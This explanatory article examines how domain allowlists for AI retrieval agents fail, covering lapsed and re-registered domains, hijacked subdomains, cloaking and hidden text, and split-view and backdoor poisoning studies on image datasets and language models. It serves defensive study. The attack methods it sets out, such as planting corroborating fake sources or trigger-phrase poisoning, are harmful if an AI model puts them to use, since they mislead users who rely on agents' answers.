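# How trusted-domain allowlists fail: expired domains, timed Wikipedia edits, and the remedies

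## What does a trusted-domain allowlist check, and what does it assume?

A retrieval agent is an AI system that searches for or fetches documents and bases its answers or actions on them. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up on the web before replying, as do research and coding assistants built on models such as Claude and Gemini. Anyone can publish on the web, including people who post false pages on purpose, so developers often give an agent a trusted-domain allowlist, which is a list of web domains whose pages the agent may use or is instructed to believe. The domain is the part of a web address that names the site. In docs.example.org/guide, the domain is example.org, docs.example.org is one of its subdomains, and /guide is a path within the site.

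Software can enforce an allowlist by discarding everything from other sites before the model receives it. An allowlist can also be written into the model's instructions, but the model may misapply or ignore it. The search tools that AI providers sell to developers offer software enforcement.

### From query to answer

A sample request in OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* asks how doctors use semaglutide to treat diabetes and limits the agent to five sites: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, the CDC and the FDA.

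The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's guide *Web search tool*, its Claude models search when a question depends on recent or changing information and answer from training when the matter is stable. An allowlist has no effect on answers from training. If the model searches, it writes a query, and the provider's search service runs it against an index of pages that a crawler visited earlier. The allowlist first applies at this step, when the service returns results only from listed sites. Each result includes an address, a title and usually some text from the page.

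If that text isn't enough, the model opens one of the pages. In Anthropic's system, a separate fetch tool does this after checking the page's address against its own allowlist. If a developer sets an allowlist only on the search tool, the model can still reach unlisted domains, because the fetch tool may open addresses found in pages it fetched earlier.

The fetch may return the live page or a cached copy, which a search service or agent has stored to read instead of the live page. The model then reads the text and writes an answer with links to its sources. OpenAI's service can also give the developer a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

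At both points, the allowlist checks only the address, not whether the text there is true or is the same text that someone once read and approved.

### The filters that providers offer

OpenAI's filter takes up to 100 domains to allow, or up to 100 to block, and each entry covers the site's subdomains. The filter works only in the company's newer API, not with the specialised search models in the older one, Chat Completions. Search reaches the live internet by default, but a developer can restrict it to stored results. *Web search*, OpenAI's separate guide for its agent-building interface, describes this choice as three modes (live, cached and disabled). It also gives a limit of 100 allowed domains and applies no filter unless the developer sets one.

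Anthropic's *Server tools* describes more detailed rules. An entry for a whole domain also covers its subdomains, but an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain. A developer can use an allowlist or a blocklist, but a request with both fails with an error. Search entries may include a path, so a developer can allow a site's blog and leave out the rest. The fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. This is harmless on a fetch allowlist, because the tool refuses the page, but on a fetch blocklist the entry would block nothing.

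For Google's main tool, Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* describes a list of domains to exclude but no allowlist ("grounding" is Google's word for tying a model's answer to retrieved sources). Developers on the same platform who want an allowlist can search through an outside provider, Exa, which allows up to 1,200 included domains according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search*.

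Despite these differences, all the tools compare the domain name in an address with the names on a list. Each entry is just a string, and doesn't record when the domain was vetted or who held it at the time.

### What the check keeps out

Comparing domain names is a crude test, but it blocks many bad links. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping answers included links to cloned versions of two British retailers, the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley and the homeware chain Dunelm. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the clones copied the look of the real shops, offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. Their addresses combined a familiar brand with a plausible extra word, so a hurried shopper could easily mistake them for the real ones. An allowlist of genuine retailers blocks such addresses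 because they don't match any on the list, however convincing the page looks.

In the Russell & Bromley case, search alone struggled because it had no genuine shop to rank above the fakes. The company went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so the official site shoppers were looking for no longer existed. With an allowlist, the agent would have found either Next's pages or nothing, and both are better than a fraudulent checkout.

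A subtler kind of lookalike domain replaces a letter with a similar-looking one from another alphabet. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that such addresses can get past domain filters, and advises developers to use only plain ASCII characters (the basic Latin set) in their lists and to audit them for odd entries. A strict comparison against a clean list still rejects these addresses, so the risk comes from careless lists and from software that converts characters inconsistently.

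An allowlist also works well against invented claims on a private site. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a BBC technology reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put him first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

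Schneier attributes this to training data, but the speed suggests that the chatbots probably searched, found the only page on the subject and summarised it. If so, an allowlist of established publishers would have kept the page out and left the agent with nothing to report about hot-dog rankings, which would have been the correct result.

Both cases are single demonstrations. In a controlled study from June 2026, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues measured how often 13 language models would recommend a product or service because fabricated pages promoted it. They wrote 44 questions, divided evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology, and put a program between each model and the search engine. The program served stored copies of real Google results, ten at a time, and in the manipulated cases replaced the top result or the top three with fabrications.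 Each model was tested on every question once with clean results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model. An AI judge then decided whether the final answer recommended the planted brand.

The success rate of the attacks ran from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini up to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. The type of manipulation mattered about as much as the model:

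| What the fabricated results did | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hid instructions to the agent in the page | 0.3% |
| Put the claim in the search snippet but not in the page | 1.2% |
| Hid false evidence in the page | 2.4% |
| Imitated one institutional source | 14.2% |
| Imitated several independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| Imitated an authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

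The models mostly resisted or never absorbed hidden commands, but they were much worse at detecting false evidence. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of agreeing sources on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page made no real difference, and neither did the fabrications' position in the ranking. Instructing the models to scrutinise and cross-check sources helped but didn't solve the problem. It lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7.

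The test placed a false page at or near the top of the results for every attacked question, so these figures measure what happens once an attacker has reached the agent, not how often attackers do. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models tested, though Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on every case in a sample. The models tested are also a little old. The providers' documentation now uses GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, and the ranking may not hold for newer models.

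The assumption in Chen and colleagues' study that matters most for allowlists is that the attacker does not control real high-authority domains, such as .gov, .edu and Wikipedia. Under that assumption, an allowlist of such sites would have removed every fabricated page before any model read it, a far better result than the warning achieved. But the study does not test false text on a genuine .gov site or in a real Wikipedia article, where attacks could well succeed more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so well partly because it flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the clean ones, and a single altered page on a respected site would not show signs of coordination.

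### Four assumptions behind a trusted name

A domain's holder pays a registrar, a company that sells registrations, to lease the name for a fixed term (one to ten years under .com) and keeps it only by renewing. An allowlist entry has no expiry date. Anyone who relies on one assumes that the same party still holds the domain, that the page has not changed, that the server sends every visitor the same page, and that the site's owner controls the content of all its pages.

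Suppose a small medical society merges with a larger one and lets its old domain name expire. If a stranger then registers the domain, every allowlist that includes it accepts the stranger's pages. The software is still working correctly, because the domain still matches the entry on the list.

A page can also change while its address and owner stay the same. After some chatbots said the hot-dog article might be a joke, the reporter who wrote it added the line "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. This is one person's impression of a few chatbots. Researchers call it split-view poisoning when an attacker exploits the difference between the content somebody vetted and the content a system later reads.

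The assumption that every visitor receives the same page is easy to overlook because a person checking a site sees only what the server sends to them. A server receives each visitor's network address and usually a line of text identifying the browser or crawler. The site's operator can use these to send one page to humans and another to AI crawlers, a practice search engines call cloaking. A person who vets such a site in an ordinary browser approves a page that the agent never receives. With hidden text, an agent can also read something a human doesn't see, even when both receive the same page. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted brand in 18.2% of cases where the page contained false evidence hidden from human readers.

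The last assumption is that a domain's owner controls what appears on it. Almost anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, so a false sentence can appear there without the approval of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. OpenAI's semaglutide request blocks Wikipedia, along with Reddit and Quora, whose users also write the pages. Anthropic's example of a good search answer, on the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, cites Wikipedia. Both choices are defensible for their purposes. But even OpenAI's cautious list includes ClinicalTrials.gov, where the sponsors and investigators of clinical trials write the records, and the government agency that runs the registry does not vouch for their science. An allowlist entry also covers subdomains automatically, so if a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, one entry for the company admits all of its customers.

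An allowlist gives every listed site the same trust, but its assumptions are weaker on some sites than on others. Only eligible public bodies can register a .gov name, so a stranger is unlikely to acquire one, though the site may still publish other people's text. Wikipedia's ownership is stable, but its text is open to public editing by design. A small society's site has only a handful of authors, but keeping its domain depends on somebody remembering to renew it.

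### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call the general fault a gap between time of check and time of use. In the textbook case, a program correctly determines that a user may open a file, but somebody swaps the file for another before the program opens it, so the check no longer applies.

An allowlist relies on the judgement a person made when adding a site to the list. At each request, the filter repeats only the comparison of names. By the time of use, when the agent reads the text, the person's judgement may be months or years old. If the agent reads a cached copy, the date of the copy matters too. Suppose somebody vets a site in January, the search service copies one of its pages in June, and the agent reads the copy in July. Anything that changed between January and June reaches the agent unexamined. Changes made to the live page in July don't reach the agent, whether they add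 a false statement or correct one that was there in June.

Developers can see only some of these dates. Anthropic warns that its fetch tool caches pages and may not return the latest version. Each result includes the time of retrieval, and newer versions of the tool let developers bypass the cache. Anthropic's search results also include the date the site was last updated. A developer who had recorded when each site was vetted could compare that date with the last update and see whether the site had changed since, but not what had changed, and a busy site will always have changed. With an allowlist, the dangerous interval lasts from when someone approves a site until someone reviews it again, compared with a fraction of a second in the textbook case.

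## How does a trusted domain pass to a new owner, and have AI systems been misled by it?

Under the rules for .com and most other general endings, the medical society that forgot about its old domain would usually have at least a month after the registration ended to notice and renew it. Its website would stop working before a stranger could register the name in the ordinary way. How much warning the makers of an allowlist get depends on these rules.

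### After a missed renewal

ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates the internet's system of names and sets minimum rules for the companies that sell and record them. A domain's holder deals with a registrar, while a registry keeps the master record of all domains with a given ending, as Verisign does for .com. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, updated in February 2024, requires the registrar to warn the holder about a month before the registration ends and again about a week before. If nobody renews, the registrar must send another notice within five days of expiry.

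The notices usually go by email. If the society's only contact address is at the expiring domain, it will stop receiving messages once the registrar disconnects the name. ICANN suggests that registrars advise holders to give a second email address at a different domain, but it doesn't require them to.

The periods that follow vary with the ending. OpusDNS, a domain-services company, lists these for .com:

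| Stage | Length | Can the old holder recover the name? | What a visitor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Up to 45 days | Yes, by renewing | The old site at first, later an expiry notice or an error |
| Redemption | 30 days | Yes, usually for an extra fee | An error |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | No | An error |
| Release | No limit | Only by registering it before anyone else does | Whatever the new holder publishes |

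The grace period protects the holder less than the table suggests. According to the Verisign agreements that Law Insider reproduces, the registry automatically renews a registration the day after it ends and refunds the registrar's fee if the registrar deletes the name within 45 days. This is a billing arrangement between the registry and the registrar, and ICANN allows the registrar to delete an expired name at any time. Because of the automatic renewal, the registry's record can show another year remaining on a name that its holder has not paid for.

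ICANN requires the registrar to stop the name from leading to the old website for at least the last eight days in which the old holder can still renew. If the registrar shows visitors its own page instead, that page must state clearly that the registration has expired. In ICANN's example, a registration ends on 1 October and the registrar deletes it on 20 October, so the old site must be offline from 12 October at the latest. The redemption period then lasts until about 19 November, and the registry releases the name five days later, according to ICANN's list of domain status codes.

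A .com name can therefore become free as soon as 35 days after a missed renewal if the registrar deletes it at once, or after about 80 days if the registrar uses the whole grace period. The site is down for at least 35 days either way. An agent that fetched the live page during that time would get an error or an expiry notice, but one reading a cached copy might not detect the lapse.

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)* lets registrars keep expired names alive in extenuating circumstances, and points to ICANN's help for domain holders in areas struck by Hurricane Maria. Other names can be lost sooner than usual. The web-hosting company Vercel warns in its *lifecycle of a domain* that some domain endings skip the redemption period. National endings such as .uk and .de have their own rules, so no single timetable covers an allowlist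 with sites from several countries.

### Sales before deletion, and the race for released names

Many expired names never reach the release stage. Registration agreements often let a registrar replace the old holder in the public record with itself, an affiliate or a third party once the registration has ended. Konings (2011) described this practice for ICANN in *Final Report on the Post-Expiration Domain Name Recovery Policy Development Process* and noted that nobody on the project had studied how common it was.

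ICANN's current policy allows a registrar to pass an expired domain to a new owner without deleting the registration. The previous holder keeps the right to renew, and the registrar must keep sending that person the notices. But ICANN wrote its rule requiring eight days offline for registrations that end in deletion, so a name that a registrar auctions instead may come back online sooner with a new holder. The registry records no deletion and the name keeps its original creation date, so a lookup could show a registration that is 20 years old.

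Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017) found in *Game of Registrars* that about 10% of .com names got a new holder on the same day the registry deleted the old registration. Under .org, more than half of the same-day registrations took place within a 30-second period.

A person can't register a name that quickly by hand, so companies known as drop-catching services take orders in advance and use software to request the name from the registry as soon as it becomes available. Registries limit how many requests each registrar can make, so the services have acquired many registrars. At the time of the study, they controlled over 75% of all accredited registrars and made more than 80% of all attempts to create a domain, but accounted for at most 9.5% of the successful ones. These figures are almost a decade old, and the market may have changed.

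Many bidders compete for a small share of lapsed domains, because most have no value to anyone but the former owner. The valuable ones tend to have visitors, a memorable word or links from well-known sites. A name that somebody once thought worth adding to an allowlist is more likely than most to have those links.

### Abandoned subdomains

A stranger can also publish under a trusted domain without acquiring it. Large organisations often host a conference site, survey or data archive on another company's servers, and point one of their subdomains there with a domain name system (DNS) record. When the project ends, someone closes the hosting account but forgets to delete the record, so the subdomain still points to an address that no customer is using. If the hosting company lets another customer claim that address, that customer controls what appears on the organisation's subdomain.

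Liu, Hao and Wang (2016), in *All Your DNS Records Point to Us*, found 467 of these leftover records that an outsider could exploit, on 277 of the 10,000 most popular websites and in 52 .edu domains.

In May 2025 the security company Infoblox described a criminal group it named Hazy Hawk, which had taken over abandoned cloud addresses behind subdomains of the CDC, the American public health agency, and used them to steer visitors to scams. Limits on who can register a .gov name did not prevent this, because the CDC never lost its domain.

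The allowlist in OpenAI's semaglutide example includes the CDC, so it would have let through a page on one of the hijacked subdomains. Infoblox didn't report that any AI system had read such a page, and the hijackers seem to have wanted human clicks. Anthropic lets developers list specific subdomains, which is a partial defence, but they need to know in advance which ones hold the pages they want.

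### Residual trust and its measurement

After a domain lapses and someone else registers it, links and bookmarks still lead to it, and programs written years earlier still send it requests. Residual trust is the trust a domain keeps after its owner changes. Allowlist entries are a clear example, as are addresses on lists of training data. Researchers have shown that outsiders can buy lapsed domains on such lists.

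*Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) measured how often people abuse this inheritance. The study combined six years of domain registration data with public blacklists and the addresses that malware looks up. Among domains that had expired and been re-registered for malicious purposes, it counted 27,758 on blacklists and 238,279 that malware had contacted. The researchers also built a program that flags likely changes of owner from traffic data alone, which bears on whether retrieval systems can do the same.

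The blacklist count shows that the abuse is real and common, but it omits the kind that would matter most to a retrieval agent. Blacklists record sites that spread malware, steal passwords or send spam. They aren't designed to catch a re-registered medical domain with a calm, well-written page that gives the wrong dose of a drug, though such a page would harm readers. The true number of misused names is therefore probably higher, but these data don't show by how much.

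Miramirkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, registered 201 lapsed domains and recorded the traffic they received. The domains received about 650 million requests from roughly 5.5 million network addresses, or nearly 120 per address. That average suggests that much of the traffic came from software, since few people would return so often to a site that no longer exists.

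They chose names that still attracted traffic, so an ordinary lapsed domain would receive far less. But the result is useful here because a program that has always fetched a file from an address will usually fetch it again from whoever now controls that address, whereas a person who visits a charity's website and finds a casino knows that something is wrong. Retrieval agents fall somewhere in between, since a language model can read the page and might notice that the subject has changed, but none of these studies tested that.

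### Old names with new content

In 2011 Justice Samuel Alito of the United States Supreme Court cited a web page in his opinion in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a case about violent video games. The domain later lapsed, and somebody bought it and posted a message there teasing Alito for relying on a page that could vanish. Adam Liptak reported the prank in his 2013 New York Times article *In Supreme Court Opinions, Web Links to Nowhere*. He also described research by Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig, who found that about half of the links in the court's opinions no longer led to the material the justices had cited.

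The prankster announced the change, but someone promoting a legal argument could have put up a plausible page instead. A legal research agent that followed the court's own citation would have had good reason to trust the replacement.

*How to hijack a journal* (Bohannon, 2015, *Science*) describes fraudsters who register a journal's domain when the publisher forgets to renew it. They then run a copy of the journal and collect publication fees from researchers who think they are dealing with the original. Bohannon showed how easy this was by registering the lapsed domain of a Croatian art journal himself. People who build AI research assistants are especially likely to put journals on their allowlists. A list of genuine domains would exclude the many hijacked journals that use a lookalike address, but not a copy at the journal's real address.

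New owners use news and culture sites differently, mostly to earn advertising money. The Hairpin, a well-liked American website for women, closed in 2018. *Wired* reported in 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur had acquired the domain and was filling it with AI-generated articles. Later that year *404 Media* reported that The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a technology site its owner shut down in 2015, was back with AI-written articles under the names of former staff.

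The Apple site's new operator said it had bought the domain from Yahoo, so the domain was sold rather than lost through a missed renewal. The former staff learned of the sale when they saw their names on articles they hadn't written. A sale gives allowlist maintainers less warning than a lapse because it requires no redemption period or weeks offline, and it can do the same damage.

None of these cases involved an AI system that read the new content and repeated it. They show that reputable domains have reappeared with different content, and that the people responsible include pranksters, fraudsters and advertisers.

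### The casino lists that ChatGPT cited

The most direct evidence about an AI system comes from James Brockbank, who runs the British search-marketing agency Digitaloft. In July 2025 he published the results of asking ChatGPT for recommendations and looking up the pages it cited. He focused on online casinos and related businesses because he found many examples there and because gambling is a regulated industry where bad recommendations carry serious risks.

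When Brockbank asked for a casino that requires no deposit, the answer cited a list on a domain with links from more than 9,000 others, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. Its domain rating, a score marketers use for the strength of incoming links, was 76 out of 100. Brockbank found from old copies on Archive.org that the domain had belonged to NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. The new site promoted casinos outside GamStop, the scheme through which people in Britain can block themselves from licensed gambling sites, so the people most likely to search for such casinos are those who have already tried to stop gambling.

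He found three more such domains among ChatGPT's sources on the best bookmakers. They had belonged to a drug and alcohol charity, another charity, and a British bag retailer.

Brockbank attributes a separate group of cases in his report to hacking. ChatGPT cited gambling pages on the websites of a Californian lawyer who handles domestic violence cases, a youth coalition connected with the United Nations, and an American summer camp. The lawyer was still practising and had reviews from recent weeks. The summer camp's page looked blank in a browser because its casino text was white on a white background.

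In the hacked cases the domain had not changed hands, so an ownership check would have found nothing wrong. Only the owner can fix the problem, by securing the server and removing the pages. The press sometimes blurred the distinction between hacked sites and domains with new owners. According to TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names*, the youth coalition's site had become a gambling platform, but Brockbank thought that hackers had planted pages on it. The two kinds of abuse were connected in this case, since the only outbound link on the coalition's casino list led to a country hotel's former domain, which now also carried casino content.

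### How far the casino findings go

Brockbank documented each case with screenshots, and his basic claim that ChatGPT cited casino lists on domains with a respectable past is credible. How often this happened is unknown, because he did not say how many questions he asked or how many of the cited pages were sound. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* describes the work as personal testing, not a comprehensive study. He also chose gambling because examples were plentiful there. Gambling businesses pay well for customers and many can't advertise freely, so the sector is probably one of the worst affected, and a test on a topic such as museum opening hours might have found nothing.

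Calling a domain "expired" is partly an inference, because an archive shows that a site's content changed but not whether the old holder missed a renewal, sold the name or gave it away. For a charity that had closed, a missed renewal is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require the registration history.

Brockbank has better evidence that the citations happened than for why they happened. He had no doubt that ChatGPT used the former NVA domain because of its authority, the reputation it had built up through links. He also suspected that ChatGPT prefers recent pages, because all the casino lists were dated within the previous month. Both ideas are plausible, but he tested neither. The lists may also have matched the wording of the questions unusually well, or the search service may have had few better pages on no-deposit casinos. To separate these explanations, someone would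 have to publish equivalent lists on an old domain and a new one, and compare how often ChatGPT cited each.

He was more careful about motive, allowing that the people behind the pages might have built them for the links, to raise other sites in ordinary search results, and that ChatGPT came across them by accident. If so, they were trying to manipulate Google, as spammers had for years, and were not targeting an AI system.

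Brockbank also concluded that ChatGPT was "absolutely not filtering out" repurposed domains, but a handful of bad citations shows only that some such pages got through. A filter that stopped nine out of ten would look the same to someone who collected only the failures. TechRadar went further and told its readers that ChatGPT cannot verify who owns a site. Brockbank could not see inside OpenAI's system and offered no evidence on that point.

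For allowlists, the findings are suggestive at best. Nothing shows that the consumer version of ChatGPT was choosing its sources from a fixed list of trusted domains. The casino pages were probably helped by a search ranking, where trust comes in degrees, whereas an allowlist either includes a domain or doesn't.

An allowlist might have helped. A developer who built a gambling assistant would list regulators and perhaps some consumer organisations, not an arts charity, so the casino page on NVA's old domain would never have reached the model. The danger is greater when the list is general, such as a long list of reputable organisations compiled from the sites that major broadcasters link to. NVA would have qualified for such a list, which would then have let the casino page through. The danger is greater still when the new content stays on the old subject, because neither the reader nor the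 model has an obvious clue that the domain has changed hands.

In March 2026 the Guardian tested Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that all five could be led to recommend casinos with no licence to operate in Britain. ABP Live's *AI Chatbots Now Suggest Illegal Casinos* describes the test but doesn't identify the web pages the chatbots relied on. Expired domains may have contributed, but chatbots may also recommend offshore casinos whenever people ask for the biggest bonus, whatever the source. In that case, removing every re-registered domain would change less than Brockbank's examples suggest.

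### Dead shops in chatbot answers

Retailers also leave old domains behind, and a larger study in 2026 found some of them in AI shopping answers. In September, Podqi, which protects brands against counterfeits, and the AI search firm Gauge asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity shopping questions about 151 brands. According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), they collected 2,265 answers from each service and examined the 4,437 domains that appeared in them. Podqi classed 718 of the domains as risky. It suspected 351 of being fake shops, and the other 367 were inactive.

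About 8% of all the domains were therefore dead. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* explains that Podqi used this label for addresses that led nowhere or to an empty page, and counted them as risky because somebody else could take over the name and open a counterfeit shop there. Until that happens, a dead address only wastes a shopper's time. A company can also switch off a server and keep paying for the name for years, so the number that a stranger could register is probably lower than 367.

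The study is less useful here because it did not count the shops that had already come back under a new owner. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* reports that the risky group included former brand domains that third parties had bought, and Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes sites that "puppeted" dead retailers. Neither article gives a number. Some of the 351 suspected fakes must be such sites, but they could be a handful or a majority.

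The most widely reported figure was that 9% of the answers contained a risky site. Of those answers, 57% presented the site as a place to shop and only 9% gave a warning. These figures don't measure how often AI systems are misled by domains that have changed owners, because they combine fake shops, sellers of counterfeits and dead addresses. In one of Clubic's examples, ChatGPT warned a shopper that copies of Birkenstock sandals were common on cut-price marketplaces, but then cited an inactive address with the brand's name in it as a source.

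Podqi sells protection against this kind of abuse, so it has an interest in alarming results. It also chose the questions and brands in advance, and some of the brands were streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. The study does support the narrower claim that chatbots regularly cite shop addresses that no one operates.

The companies replied in general terms. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was improving its safeguards against deceptive sites in shopping results. Google's spokesperson pointed to the source links that Gemini displays so users can check for themselves. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* reports that Perplexity considered its system good compared with competitors, though not faultless. In these replies, none of the three companies mentioned checking whether a domain had changed hands.

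OpenAI does act on individual reports. After Ask Silver found clones of the Russell & Bromley and Dunelm websites, OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index, according to TechSpot. But those clones had new addresses, so their removal is little evidence of how OpenAI handles an old address with a new owner.

The security firm Netcraft has come closest to a measurement over time. In 2025 it found that 34% of the sites AI assistants gave when asked about brands did not belong to the brand, and many were unclaimed or parked domains (registered names with no real site on them). In June 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained a malicious link, and that these links led to live sites controlled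 by attackers. Netcraft attributes much of the problem to poor judgement about current web pages, whereas earlier assistants had often invented addresses. The two tests used different systems, so the percentages do not form a trend. Netcraft also did not sort the malicious sites by how the attackers had obtained their domains, so its figures do not distinguish a re-registered shop from a newly invented one.

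## What is split-view poisoning, and does it apply to agents that read live pages?

The best measurements of how useful a lapsed domain is to an attacker come from research on training data, not chatbot answers. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied the large collections of captioned pictures used to train image models. They found that a stranger could cheaply take control of some of the pictures after a collection came out, and named the attack split-view poisoning. An allowlist has the same weakness, though several of the paper's numbers don't apply to it.

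### Addresses without contents

LAION-5B, one of the largest image-caption datasets, has about five billion entries, and its pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Storing them is expensive, and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems, so the makers of such datasets usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead. Software typically takes each caption from the page where the picture appeared. To train a model on the dataset, people run a program that visits each address and saves whatever comes back.

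For each entry in the list, the maintainer's software visits an address, finds a picture and records the caption. A user who later downloads a picture from that address assumes it is the same one, but can't check because the list holds only the address and the caption. In split-view poisoning, someone deliberately makes the second picture differ from the first.

Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little skill or money. The attacker can change what a few addresses return, but can't alter the captions, add entries or get help from the people who maintain and download the dataset. Hacking a web server would make this possible, but the study concentrated on the simpler method of registering a domain that its owner has let lapse. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because whoever holds the domain answers every later request.

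### Prices, downloads and a simulated attack

The researchers examined ten datasets published between 2010 and 2022. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. Then they checked which of the expired names a registrar was offering for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which are slow and expensive to buy. The results for six of the datasets were:

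| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

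Older datasets generally had a larger share of expired domains, although COYO-700M's share was about twice that of LAION-400M, which is a year older. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Earlier research had planted targeted errors in models by corrupting about 0.01% of the training data.

The researchers tested COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains had expired before the release. An allowlist that takes months to compile and approve can also contain expired domains by the time it is first used.

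This matters mainly if people still download the datasets, so the team registered six expired domains for each one, three that had hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random, and logged visitors for a year. The domains received about 15 million requests a month. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. For CC-3M, 64 of 2,401 network addresses a month met both conditions.

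Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner of the domains could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because their method missed anyone who spread a download across several network addresses or took only part of a dataset. They poisoned none of these downloads, because their server answered every image request with an error. A notice on each domain offered to return it to any owner who had lost it by accident, but nobody got in touch.

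To see what an attack could achieve, they swapped some of the pictures in LAION-400M on their own computers, leaving the captions unchanged. They then used the dataset to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions. The swapped pictures were meant to make the model mislabel one particular image. With 1,000 swapped pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as sexual, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

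The $60 and the 60% refer to different purchases, though press summaries can easily conflate them. The $60 would buy the cheapest pictures available, whatever their captions. The simulation behind the 60% needed pictures with suitable captions, and the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains that hosted them. They trained only one model, so the success rates are rough.

Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. They also warned the maintainers, and six of the datasets now include a content hash for each picture, so downloaders can reject any that have changed. The study is therefore partly out of date, although three large datasets published in 2023 still came without hashes.

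### From a dataset to an allowlist

An allowlist also stores names without contents. Each entry implies that somebody judged the site reliable. Just as a poisoned dataset pairs an old caption with a new picture, an allowlist applies an old judgement to whatever page the agent fetches. Here t is the day somebody vetted the site and t′ is the moment of the fetch. Reading live pages doesn't shorten this interval, because it doesn't make the vetting any more recent.

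An allowlist entry for a whole domain is looser than a dataset entry because it also covers pages the site has not yet published. Each address in LAION-400M pointed to one file that existed when the maintainers recorded it, so they could have stored a fingerprint of that file. Unpublished pages have no vetted version, and a new owner of the domain could add a page without changing anything a reviewer had read.

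These percentages can't be applied to allowlists, though, because software gathered the addresses in LAION-400M from all over the web, whereas a person usually chooses the sites on an allowlist and tends to pick large institutions that renew their domains. The 0.71% is also a share of pictures, not of domains. An allowlist of national agencies might contain no lapsed domains, while one that includes hundreds of small journals and charities could do worse than LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues did not examine allowlists, so their work shows how an entry can become unsafe but not how many have.

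### How much false content an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They added documents to the training text that were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers used to describe these attacks by the fraction of the data that an attacker had to control, which suggested, contrary to this result, that larger models were safer because they learn from more text.

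An attacker who poisons training data may need a few hundred documents rather than a fixed share of the dataset. But teaching a model to tell a convincing lie about a drug might take more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish in response to a secret phrase, which is a much simpler effect.

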